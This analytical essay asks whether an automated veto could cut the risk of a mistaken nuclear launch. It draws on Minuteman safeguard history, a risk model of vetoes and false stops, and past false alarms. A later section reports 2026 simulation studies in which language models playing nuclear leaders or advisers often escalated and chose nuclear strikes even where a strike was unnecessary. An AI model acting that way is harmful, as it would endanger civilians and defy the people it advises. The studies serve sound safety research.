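| The order is valid, and three of the five crews refuse to act | The other two crews launch the missiles |
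| The order is valid, and no ground crew responds | An airborne crew can launch the missiles |
| One crew votes, and nobody is left to object | The vote probably takes effect when the timer ends |

Ground crews normally use a hold-off timer to lock out the airborne launch crew, and the 1996 rules forbid them to let it run down without authorisation. The timer can block the aircraft's commands but cannot launch a missile. If the missiles lose contact with all the ground centres, they start to accept commands from the aircraft. They still need a command from people, so, as The War Zone stresses, the force is not an automatic "dead hand". But ground crews cannot block a launch merely by ceasing to communicate with the missiles.

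### A panel that can only stop a launch

The 1996 rules describe a launch panel that comes very close to the stop-only idea. When only one launch centre could control a group of missiles, no second centre was left to catch its mistakes. The rules therefore required its launch panel to contain only the inhibit code and the crew to erase the launch codes, so the centre could still prevent a launch but not order one.

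The rule had an exception for crises. At certain levels of advanced readiness, the crew could keep the launch codes, and the Air Force could deliver fully coded panels from the support base. In peacetime an unauthorised launch was the greater worry, but in a crisis the lone centre might be the only one able to carry out a valid order. The exception therefore put positive control ahead of the stop-only limit when a mistaken launch was also most likely.

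The Air Force treats human vetoes the same way. Its Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Wiese explains that the program removes both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force therefore counts a crew member's veto as a safeguard only against unauthorised launches.

### The dispute over the eight zeros

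Minuteman also needed protection against crews who might launch without orders. In 1961 a committee led by the scientist James Fletcher reviewed the missile before its deployment. In the US Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), the committee called existing safety rules inadequate for "highly automated" weapons. It recommended a separate system that would keep every missile disabled until an enable order arrived over the main alert network, independently of the network that carried launch commands.

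Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, said that the Air Force installed coded locks on the missiles but made them useless. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he recounted telling Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set every lock to 00000000 and that all the crews knew it. McNamara, who recalled personally making sure that Minuteman had the locks, replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." According to Blair, the command worried much less about unauthorised launches than about the locks interfering with wartime orders.

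The Pentagon denied the story after the House Armed Services Committee asked about it. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The blog Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes more of the reply, which described enabling and launching as separate processes that relied on codes not stored in the launch centres.

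Blair (2015) responded by citing documents. According to a technical manual in force in June 1973, the code switches would stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The 1978 edition added that step. According to Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, the command needed to remove the enable code from the launch centres to end their independent ability to launch. New panels would work only with a code sent in the launch order. In Blair's view, the Air Force had described the post-1977 arrangement as if it had always existed.

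Both sides may be literally right about the zeros. According to the older manual, as Blair quotes it, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missile. The eight zeros may have been the dial setting that released this code rather than the code itself. The evidence favours Blair on the more important question of whether crews already had everything they needed to enable the missiles. The command could not have removed the code from the launch centres in 1977 unless it had been there before.

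Strategic Air Command accepted an effective lock when the lock helped it save on staff. A program called Rivet Save cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third, according to the history site Nuclear Companion, and let one officer sleep while the other stayed on watch. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so the command needed a technical barrier in its place.

If Blair is right, a military that did not want a block kept the equipment but neutralised it for about 15 years, while the civilian who had asked for it believed it worked. Crews did this by following their official checklist. Operators could also neutralise an automated veto by setting the threshold for stopping an order so high that it never acted. An inspector who confirmed only that the software was running would miss this.

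The Air Force's version is more encouraging because it implies that the service accepted a working lock from the start. But the code that opened even that lock was included in the launch order, so the lock would not have prevented a valid launch. Neither version is an example of a military accepting a safeguard that could block an order from its president.

### Checking a condition and judging a launch

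All these devices check narrow conditions. A coded lock tests whether a number matches, and an arming sensor tests whether the warhead has undergone the right motion. When crews change a missile's target by remote command, a second launch centre compares the data the first is sending with another copy, and any mismatch aborts the change. According to Adkins, this is meant to prevent sabotage. The comparison can catch altered data, but it would not catch a badly chosen target if both copies matched.

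The crews' checks are almost as narrow. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* recalls an old maxim that the crew acts on a complete and authentic launch message even if the cook brings it with lunch. Training aimed to make this response automatic. Crews withhold a launch when they have no authenticated order, not when they doubt the warning that led to one.

Engineers can analyse how a safeguard might fail when it answers a narrow question, such as whether a code is correct. An eight-digit lock has 100 million combinations, so a single random guess has a one in 100 million chance of opening it if the number is secret and the mechanism works. Engineers can test the mechanism thousands of times and study how it might fail. The Fletcher committee asked for this kind of work on the electromechanical decoder and on interference between communication lines, and wanted more realistic estimates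 of failure probability. It also wanted research on how crews would respond to repeated false alarms, which the hardware calculation does not cover.

Even simple devices created unexpected dangers. Blair quotes a warning in a 1962 Minuteman manual about an alarm that indicated about half the conditions for launch had been met. One more error or malfunction could then start the countdown. The crew would begin calibrating the missile, which would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and 40 minutes. If that was not enough, Blair writes, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

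A learned system, meaning software that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, would be much harder to analyse. Designers could measure the errors of a false-alarm detector like Sankaran's on past cases and simulations, but there have been few serious false alarms to learn from and no real nuclear missile attack on the United States. Crews can send the real inhibit code to a missile every morning and see whether the missile responds, but there is no equivalent daily test of whether software would recognise the next false alarm.

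A simple program, with no machine learning, could veto a launch by holding the order until two independent types of sensor had reported an attack. Engineers could analyse that rule much as they would a lock or an arming sensor, and officers could understand why it had stopped an order. Meeting the rule would not establish that the launch was justified. The program would pass an order based on two false reports, and hold a valid one if the attack had already destroyed the radar.

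## How much could an automated veto lower the risk of a mistaken launch?

An automated veto is one more check that a launch order has to pass. Its benefit depends on how many mistaken orders leaders would give and how many of those the veto would stop. Five quantities are enough for a first calculation:

- f is the number of serious false alarms a year.
- p is the chance that a leader orders a launch on one of them.
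- s is the share of mistaken orders that the veto stops.
- v is the number of valid orders a year, meaning properly authorised orders that do not rest on false information.
- b is the share of valid orders that the veto wrongly stops.

The yearly rates of the two errors are then

mistaken launches = f × p × (1 − s)

false stops = v × b

If leaders override a stop, the launch still goes ahead, so s counts only the stops they leave in place. A machine that stops 80 per cent of mistaken orders has an s of only 0.4 if leaders override half of those stops.

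In an invented example, a country has one serious false alarm every ten years (f = 0.1), and its leader would order a launch in response to one in a hundred of them (p = 0.01). Without a veto, the rate of mistaken launches is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. A veto that stops 80 per cent of mistaken orders (s = 0.8) lowers the rate to 0.0002 a year.

### Weighing the two errors

Let M again be the harm done by a mistaken launch, and let D now be the harm done by a false stop. The veto is worth having when

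f × p × s × M > v × b × D

The left side is the harm the veto prevents in an average year, and the right side is the harm it causes. Suppose the country in the example has one valid order every 2,000 years (v = 0.0005) and the veto wrongly stops 5 per cent of valid orders (b = 0.05). The veto then prevents 0.0008 mistaken launches a year and causes 0.000025 false stops. It is worth having unless a false stop does more than 32 times as much harm as a mistaken launch. D depends mainly on whether a false stop delays retaliation or prevents it.

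In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations, where people sometimes reject good projects and sometimes approve bad ones. In a hierarchy, every level has to approve a project, just as a launch would need the president, the crews and the machine. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as it would be if either a leader or a machine could launch. Requiring more approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

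The right balance depends on a ratio they call β, the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones. For orders that a leader has already given, the equivalent is

β = (f × p × M) / (v × D)

and the condition for having the veto becomes β > b / s. If nearly all the harm would come from mistaken orders, β is high and even a clumsy veto is worthwhile. If β is close to zero, any extra check does more harm than good.

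Sah and Stiglitz also asked how many approvals a committee should require as it grows. Each new member raises the best number by less than one, unless the best rule is already unanimity or automatic acceptance. Adding a veto always raises the required number by one, because every check has to pass.

In the earlier example of five independent checks, Sah and Stiglitz's formula implies that requiring all five approvals is best only if β, calculated before any of the checks, is above about 107. If β is between about 0.12 and 107, it is better to require any four. Requiring four approvals instead of five reduces the share of valid orders stopped from about one in 20 to about one in 1,000, but raises the share of invalid orders passed from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,200. The Minuteman rule is more permissive still, requiring only two votes from five launch centres.

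The theory covers only part of the nuclear problem. Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation wants the same outcome and that people disagree only because their information is incomplete. That assumption fits a mistaken launch, but not a dispute over a deliberate first strike. They also assume that each member communicates only approval or rejection, whereas an automated system could also display the reasons for its veto.

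### When the same evidence misleads the leader and the machine

The share of mistaken orders that a veto stops may be much lower than the share of false alarms it recognises. A leader gives a mistaken order only after a false alarm has seemed real, and the most convincing false alarms are probably also the hardest for a machine to recognise as false.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 false alarms, 950 are crude and 50 are realistic. Leaders order a launch on one of the crude alarms and nine of the realistic ones, so p is 0.01. The machine recognises 80 per cent of the crude alarms and 25 per cent of the realistic ones, or 77 per cent of all the alarms, but it stops only about 30 per cent of the mistaken orders. With s = 0.3, the rate of mistaken launches falls from 0.001 to 0.0007 a year. A test that used typical false alarms would put s at about 0.77 and wrongly predict a fall to 0.0002.

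The training tape of 1979, for example, could also have misled software that read the same data as the officers. To keep s high, the machine needs evidence that the leader and the officers have not already used, or a different way of judging the same evidence.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on security at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, that adding guards can make the sites less secure. His first reason is that backups can fail together through what engineers call a common-mode error, a fault that disables all the components at once. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan illustrates this with jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them.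 He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines in this way.

On that assumption, the best number of engines is easy to work out. Let e be the small chance that an engine fails during a flight, and suppose the aircraft can fly on any one engine. The chance of a crash is e with one engine, about 0.8e with two, and about 1.2e with three. Almost all of the risk with two engines comes from failures that destroy both. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

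A veto cannot fire a missile, so adding one does not carry quite the same risk as adding an aircraft engine that might explode. The machine and the officers are more likely to fail together because they rely on the same data link, power supply or intelligence report. Two vetoes that use the same feed would give little more protection than one, but each would add its own false stops.

### When people rely on the veto

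The calculation so far keeps p fixed, but a leader who expects the machine to catch mistakes may order a launch on weaker evidence, which would raise p. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.03 while s is 0.3, the rate becomes 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.0021 a year, about twice the rate with no veto.

Let p₀ be the chance without a veto and p₁ the chance with one. The veto lowers the rate of mistaken launches only if

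f × p₁ × (1 − s) < f × p₀

which means that

p₁ / p₀ < 1 / (1 − s)

Before the benefit disappears, p can rise by a factor of about 1.4 if s = 0.3, 2 if s = 0.5, and 5 if s = 0.8. A weak veto therefore leaves little room for people to become less careful.

| Situation | p | s | Mistaken launches a year | Roughly one in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No veto | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Veto with independent evidence | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
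| Veto that shares the leader's evidence | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0007 | 1,400 years |
| Independent evidence, less careful leader | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |
| Shared evidence, less careful leader | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.0021 | 480 years |

Counting false stops as well makes the limit stricter. With s = 0.3, v = 0.0005, b = 0.05 and equal harm from the two errors, the factor falls only slightly, from 1.43 to 1.39. Warning teams can also use up the margin before the leader is involved. If they pass on more doubtful alarms because they expect the machine to filter them, f rises, and the limit then applies to the increase in f × p as a whole.

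Some of this relaxation could be rational. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argue in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's structure affects both the errors its members make and how those errors combine. In their model, each person sees an imperfect signal of a project's value and approves the project if the signal is above a chosen threshold. A leader who knows that a second check follows has a reason to set a lower threshold, so that the two checks together do not reject too many valid orders. The lower threshold is harmless if the second check is as good as the leader believes.

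Sagan's other two mechanisms involve less rational behavior. One is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they think others will make up for it. Engineers can often ignore this because a pump works the same way whether or not it has a spare, but guards and officers know about their backups. The other is overcompensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

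His main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which involved both a shared cause of failure and overcompensation. Each critical booster joint had two rubber seals, with the second as a backup. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold could stop the first seal from working. Four senior managers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, initially supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The launch went ahead, and the cold disabled both seals.

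The managers, in effect, raised p because they believed s was high, but the same cold had made s almost zero. This reading of the accident is contested, since the official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule and the sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasised rules that had gradually led NASA to accept more risk. Shuttle managers also had hours to discuss a known weakness, whereas a president would have minutes. The accident shows how the two problems can combine, but it can't be used to estimate how much p would rise in a nuclear command.

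*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's argument by adding guards to a computer simulation of a simple security system. The results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Neither work shows that extra safeguards usually backfire. For a launch veto, the size of the effect depends on how crews and leaders behave. The break-even factor shows how much relaxation a given design can tolerate.

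### What a stop means in a crisis

When a veto stops an order, the people in the command center need to know how likely it is that the order was mistaken. In the model, that share is

(f × p × s) / (f × p × s + v × b)

With f = 0.1, p = 0.01, s = 0.8, b = 0.05 and v = 0.0005, about 97 per cent of stops are correct, so an officer who trusted every stop would rarely be wrong. In a crisis, a real attack becomes more likely, and so does a valid order to respond. If v rises to 0.01 a year and nothing else changes, the share of correct stops falls to about 62 per cent. Nearly two in five stops then block a valid order, even though the software's error rates are the same.

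A weaker veto, with s = 0.3, does worse. The share of its stops that are correct falls from 92 per cent in calm times to 38 per cent in the crisis. It is then worth having only if a mistaken launch does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a false stop.

The assumption that nothing else changes is unrealistic, because crises also make mistaken orders more likely. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, who gave one reason. He wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. High tension could count as one of these signs, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis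 it could treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. If officers interpreted the failure of a veto's data link in the same way, the veto itself would increase f.

The share of correct stops depends on the ratio of v to f × p. If both rise twentyfold, the share stays at 97 per cent. It falls only if valid orders increase faster than mistaken ones, and nobody has measured whether they do. The designers still have to choose what counts as evidence. If the software treats high tension as evidence of an attack, it will repeat the officers' error, but if it ignores tension, it will stop more valid orders when an attack is most likely.

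### What published estimates can supply

Barrett and colleagues made the most detailed public estimate of the risk that either the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a system to fail, and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The average was 0.02 mistaken launches a year and the median was 0.009. The 90 per cent range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 0.01.

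Their figures for f depend on what counts as a serious alarm. In the American system, one suspicious sensor report leads to a first conference, confirmation by another type of sensor leads to a second, and only high confidence in an attack leads to a third, which includes the president. From 1977 to 1983 there were between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year, and either none or two at the second level. The United States is not known to have held a third-level conference. Their model's median rate of false alarms at that level was about 0.01 a year. The value of p has to match the chosen level, since a leader is far more likely to order a launch after a third-level conference than after a first-level one. The data are old because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

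There is almost no evidence for the value of p. According to the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues found no usable historical case from a crisis, so they treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response and decided against it. Their method gives an average p of 1/(n + 2) after n such decisions not to launch, which is one half for a crisis and one third for calm periods. Ten such decisions would have lowered the average to one twelfth, even if leaders were no less likely to launch. The averages also imply, very roughly, one mistaken launch for every three crises, a high figure that mostly reflects the lack of data.

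Forecasters have estimated something close to the product f × p. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that some country would detonate a nuclear weapon by 2030 in response to an attack that was not happening. The median expert answered 1.3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.1 per cent, or roughly 0.002 and 0.0002 a year. These figures cover all nuclear-armed states and include the effect of existing safeguards. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

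The survey also gives a rough idea of how common valid orders might be. The median expert put the chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation by 2030 at 1 per cent, slightly below the chance of an inadvertent one. The median superforecaster put it at 0.5 per cent, five times the chance of an inadvertent one. With s = 0.8 and b = 0.05, about 95 per cent of stops would be correct on the experts' figures and 76 per cent on the superforecasters'. These are only illustrations, because the forecasts cover detonations worldwide, including first strikes by any country, rather than one president's orders.

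The forecasts also leave M uncertain. If an inadvertent detonation occurred, the median participant would triple their estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as at least 10 million deaths. The experts' starting estimate was 5 per cent, so most of them did not expect that one mistaken launch would almost certainly cause a catastrophe on that scale. A seminar summary from the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) reports that forecasters considered ending the US president's sole authority to order a launch less important than a crisis communication system.

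None of these estimates supplies s or b for an automated veto. The model by Barrett and colleagues does suggest a rough s for a simple hold. They assume that first-level alarms last an average of y minutes before officers identify them as false, and that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially with time. If the president always cancels the order once officers find the error, a hold of h minutes gives

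s = 1 − e^(−h/y)

Barrett and colleagues' most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes, so a five-minute hold would stop 76 per cent of mistaken orders. With their highest value, 6 minutes, it would stop 57 per cent. Both percentages are probably too high, because the exponential assumption means that an alarm that has baffled officers for ten minutes is as likely to clear in the next minute as a new one. They had little data to check this assumption.

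A government also could not learn from experience whether its veto had lowered the rate of mistaken launches from 0.001 to 0.0002 a year. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 0.08 a year. By the same reasoning, it would take about 3,000 years without one to rule out a rate above 0.001.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, but considered risk analysis useful for comparing options and design changes. Comparing vetoes requires less information than estimating the total risk. If f stays the same, the rate of mistaken launches with a veto, divided by the rate without one, is (p₁/p₀) × (1 − s). Calculating this fraction requires only the veto's success rate (s) and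 the change in leaders' caution (p₁/p₀), not the true value of f or p₀. Weighing the benefit against false stops still requires estimating how often leaders would give valid and mistaken orders.

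## Could a machine tell a mistaken launch order from a valid one?

How many mistaken orders a veto stops depends on which mistakes the machine can recognise. It would have to check whether the order is authentic, meaning that the person entitled to give it did so; whether the warning of attack behind it is real; and whether the order is sound, meaning that launching makes sense given the facts. Software can settle authenticity almost completely and can sometimes test a warning. It can judge soundness only by copying somebody's opinion, because there is no agreed right answer.

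### Authenticity, warning and soundness

Checking authenticity mostly means comparing codes, which command centers and crews already do without AI. Learned software could also check the person. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes authentication as a form of pattern recognition, at which AI excels. A program might compare the voice on the line with recordings of the president. It would return a probability, whereas codes either match or don't, and a president woken at night by news of an attack might not sound much like the recordings. Better authentication would not prevent mistaken launches, because the orders for them are genuine.

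A machine could test the warning using infrared and radar data, intelligence about the enemy's forces, and the condition of the warning computers. The missiles are either in the air or not, and the answer is clear by the time they would have arrived, which is between eight and 35 minutes after launch by Sankaran's figures. Developers can therefore score a program's past answers as right or wrong, provided they have enough cases.

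There is no such test for whether an order is sound. That judgement would depend on the enemy's aims, the likely casualties, the law and the president's own purposes. Even when an attack is real, one president might launch at once and another might wait, and nobody would learn how the other choice would have turned out. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides 151 nuclear-policy scenarios for testing language models but no correct answers, because even experts can disagree starkly. Lin considers it inherently risky to use AI for subjective assessments, such as judging an enemy's intent. A developer training a model to recognise unsound orders would first have to decide whose answers counted as correct.

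A veto aimed at mistaken launches therefore has to rely mainly on testing the warning.

### What a machine would have needed in 1979 and 1983

In November 1979, a training tape fed a US warning computer simulated sensor data of a full attack. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real.

The argument depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI fed by the contaminated computer would have received only the data from the tape. One with its own lines to each satellite ground station and radar would have detected no missiles, and the mismatch with the computer's warning would have been a strong reason for a hold. A log of which tapes were running would also have helped. These safeguards don't need very intelligent software, but designers would have had to anticipate that the warning computer could itself be the source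 of the error.

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov received a false alarm caused by a sensor error. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles in flight, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, and the system reported five American launches at its highest level of confidence. A program given the positions of the sun, the satellite and the clouds might have lowered that confidence, but only if its designers had already known about this kind of reflection.

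Petrov relied on a different kind of evidence, the small number of missiles. Software could use the same reasoning through Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of an attack when new evidence arrives:

new odds of attack = old odds × (chance of this signal in a real attack / chance of this signal in a false alarm)

Suppose an officer considers an alarm equally likely to be real or false before looking at the number of missiles, and half of false alarms show five missiles or fewer. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, the odds that an alarm showing five missiles is real are 0.01/0.5, or about a 2 per cent chance. If the enemy plans for limited strikes and one real attack in four would begin this way, the chance is 33 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the result depends on a belief about enemy strategy, which no sensor measures and no record of past attacks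 could supply. A rule based on Petrov's reasoning would also become less reliable as nuclear states put more weight on limited strikes.

Petrov was less certain than the story often suggests. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), he put the odds of a real strike at 50/50, then reported a malfunction. Those odds would justify a hold if a mistaken launch would do more harm than a late response.

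During Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, General Leonard Perroots advised against raising readiness in response to a Soviet alert that was real but that the Americans could not explain. To explain the alert, a machine would have needed the exercise plan, which NATO had, and some idea of how the exercise looked from Moscow, which was much harder to get.

Perroots was also deciding whether to raise readiness, not whether to launch, so the case is only an indirect test of a veto. It does show how hard it can be to label past events for training. According to Sankaran, Perroots complained in 1989 that US intelligence still did not take seriously enough the possibility that the two countries had come unacceptably close to nuclear war. If officials disagreed for years about what the alert had meant, a developer could not simply record it as a true or false alarm.

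### Can software learn from past false alarms?

An algorithm like Sankaran's would have many minor false alarms to learn from. The conference records that Barrett and colleagues used include more than 300 such alarms from 1977 to 1983. But few of them escalated, and a mistaken launch order would probably follow one that did.

No American warning so far has been of a real attack, so a program that labeled every warning a false alarm would have been right every time. It would block every mistaken launch order, but also every valid response to an attack. Training a program on the historical record alone would not favor a better one.

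There have also been too few serious false alarms to show that a detector works. If it correctly recognised five that were not in its training data, it could still miss up to 45 per cent of such alarms, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it misses no more than one in 20 would take 59 cases without a miss, and that assumes all the alarms come from the same population, which they do not. A tape caused the 1979 alarm and reflected sunlight caused the 1983 one, so even complete knowledge of the first would have given software no special advantage with the second. Lin argues more generally that machine learning draws on existing data and handles "unknown unknowns" no better than people do, though people can sometimes guess at them.

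Developers could fill the gaps with simulated attacks and simulated faults. The 1979 training tape contained a realistic simulated attack, so a program that had learned from such simulations would have identified the tape as an attack. Simulated faults are more useful, but they cover only the faults that someone has thought of.

Past cases may be more useful as a checklist than as training data. A conventional program could check within seconds whether an exercise is running on any connected computer, whether the original sensor feeds agree with the combined display, and whether the sun is in a position known to cause reflections. Officers could see which check had caused a hold. The program would catch a repeat of an old fault but probably not a new one.

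### Software that filters and fuses sensor data

Much current work tries to stop false alarms before they reach a leader. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) reviewed Chinese technical writing on the subject. One group of researchers studied which sources of radiation cause infrared satellites to report missiles that are not there. Another proposed combining several scans inside a "prediction gate", the region where a real missile should appear next, given its path so far.

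The gate works because random noise rarely follows a missile's path. If noise has a one in 100 chance of landing in the gate on each scan, it has a one in a million chance of doing so three times in a row, assuming the scans are independent. But a bright cloud can still be bright on the next scan, so the method would remove flickering noise much better than it would have removed the reflection that caused Petrov's false alarm.

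In other Chinese studies, software fuses the data, combining measurements from several sensors into one verdict. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, continues to work if a sensor fails, and is faster. But Richter and Tom warn that it can undermine the rule that two physically different types of sensor must each detect an attack. A single confident verdict may not show whether radar and infrared both supported it. If one faulty sensor dominates the result, officers may think they have two confirmations when they have only one.

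A veto that waits for confirmation from two types of sensor would therefore need a separate assessment from each before their data are combined. Richter and Tom suggest a similar arrangement, with one algorithm for each type of sensor. They also point out that cruise missiles and stealth bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not confirm what radar detects. A strict two-sensor rule could then block a valid response to a real attack.

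These conclusions about China come from published research and doctrine, not from knowledge of the warning system. Richter and Tom infer that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor requirement, but say it is difficult to be confident.

The American evidence is also mostly expert judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will enter US nuclear systems first through warning sensors and decision aids. Austin Long expects AI to add only a modest risk of false alarms. Long reasons that AI is good at quickly combining varied inputs when it has plenty of historical data, which the United States has from observing many missile launches.

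Long's argument is convincing on whether a missile has taken off, because tests and space launches supply examples. It is weaker on whether an attack has begun. He would add intelligence on enemy readiness, which could help rule out an attack in calm times but would have made a false warning look more credible during Able Archer. Long gives no error rate, and his claim concerns software that produces warnings, which could raise few false alarms itself and still fail to recognise those from other sources.

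### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model could in principle read the intelligence, the exercise plan and the order together, which a narrow sensor program cannot do. In September 2025 Shanahan judged such models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved greatly since then, but nobody has published a test of one as a launch veto. In the closest experiments, models act as leaders or advisers in a crisis.

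An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had models run invented countries while another model summarised the results of each turn. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models in more detail.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions available. Gemini deliberately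 chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game randomly replaced some moves with more extreme ones to represent accidents.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models each advise a nuclear-armed country on a single decision. The country's opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent presented the situation as a board game, told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each version was run 30 times, in four languages. In one version the country was already certain to win, so a strike would gain nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese runs. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

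Jensen and colleagues ran the largest study. They varied the country and wording of 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

The table shows how much the answers depended on the way the experimenters set the task.

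| What changed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing except the order of the options (Jensen and colleagues) | All five answers agreed on 43 per cent of crisis prompts; 24 per cent of prompts produced both nuclear and non-nuclear choices |
| An instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English (Touchent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 37 per cent of runs instead of 93 per cent, when a strike was unnecessary |
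| The country receiving the advice (Jensen and colleagues) | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States |
| A deadline in the scenario (Payne) | GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, and in 17 per cent of those without one |

Some of this variation may be reasonable. Countries have different nuclear doctrines, and a deadline changes what a player can gain by waiting. Payne's deadlines also came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. But neither the language of the reasoning nor repeating the question should change the answer.

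A model's choices as a player in a game give little direct evidence of how well it would check a launch order. A player chooses actions to reach a goal, and in Touchent's game launching was always the best move under the rules. A checker compares someone else's order with the evidence, so a model that launches readily in a game might still detect that radar has not confirmed an attack. A tendency to escalate would also do less damage in a veto-only system than in a player, because the system cannot launch anything. The danger is that such a model would let mistaken orders through, while a very cautious model would block valid ones.

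None of the three studies gave a model a launch order with true or false warning data and asked whether to hold it. Jensen and colleagues did not offer the option of asking for more information, which is the main purpose of a hold. Payne's study came closest because it included random accidents, so players often saw an extreme move that their opponent had not intended. They could not tell these moves from deliberate ones because the game hid that information, so the result reflects missing evidence more than poor reasoning.

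The instability matters more for a veto. If the same order and the same warning can produce a hold on one run and clearance on the next, officers cannot know what a successful test proves. Taking the majority answer from several runs can reduce this problem. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are random, the majority of five runs is right about 94 per cent of the time. This does not help when the model makes the same error on every run. Consistency is not enough either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

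### Right once and right every time

The newest models are much more accurate, but they are still not fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When a group counted only if a model was right on all 16 tries, four for each variant, the same five averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent.

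Some fall is inevitable when one error in 16 tries counts as failure. If the top five models made their errors at random, only about 60 per cent of the groups would pass all 16 tries. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and a majority vote would not correct those errors.

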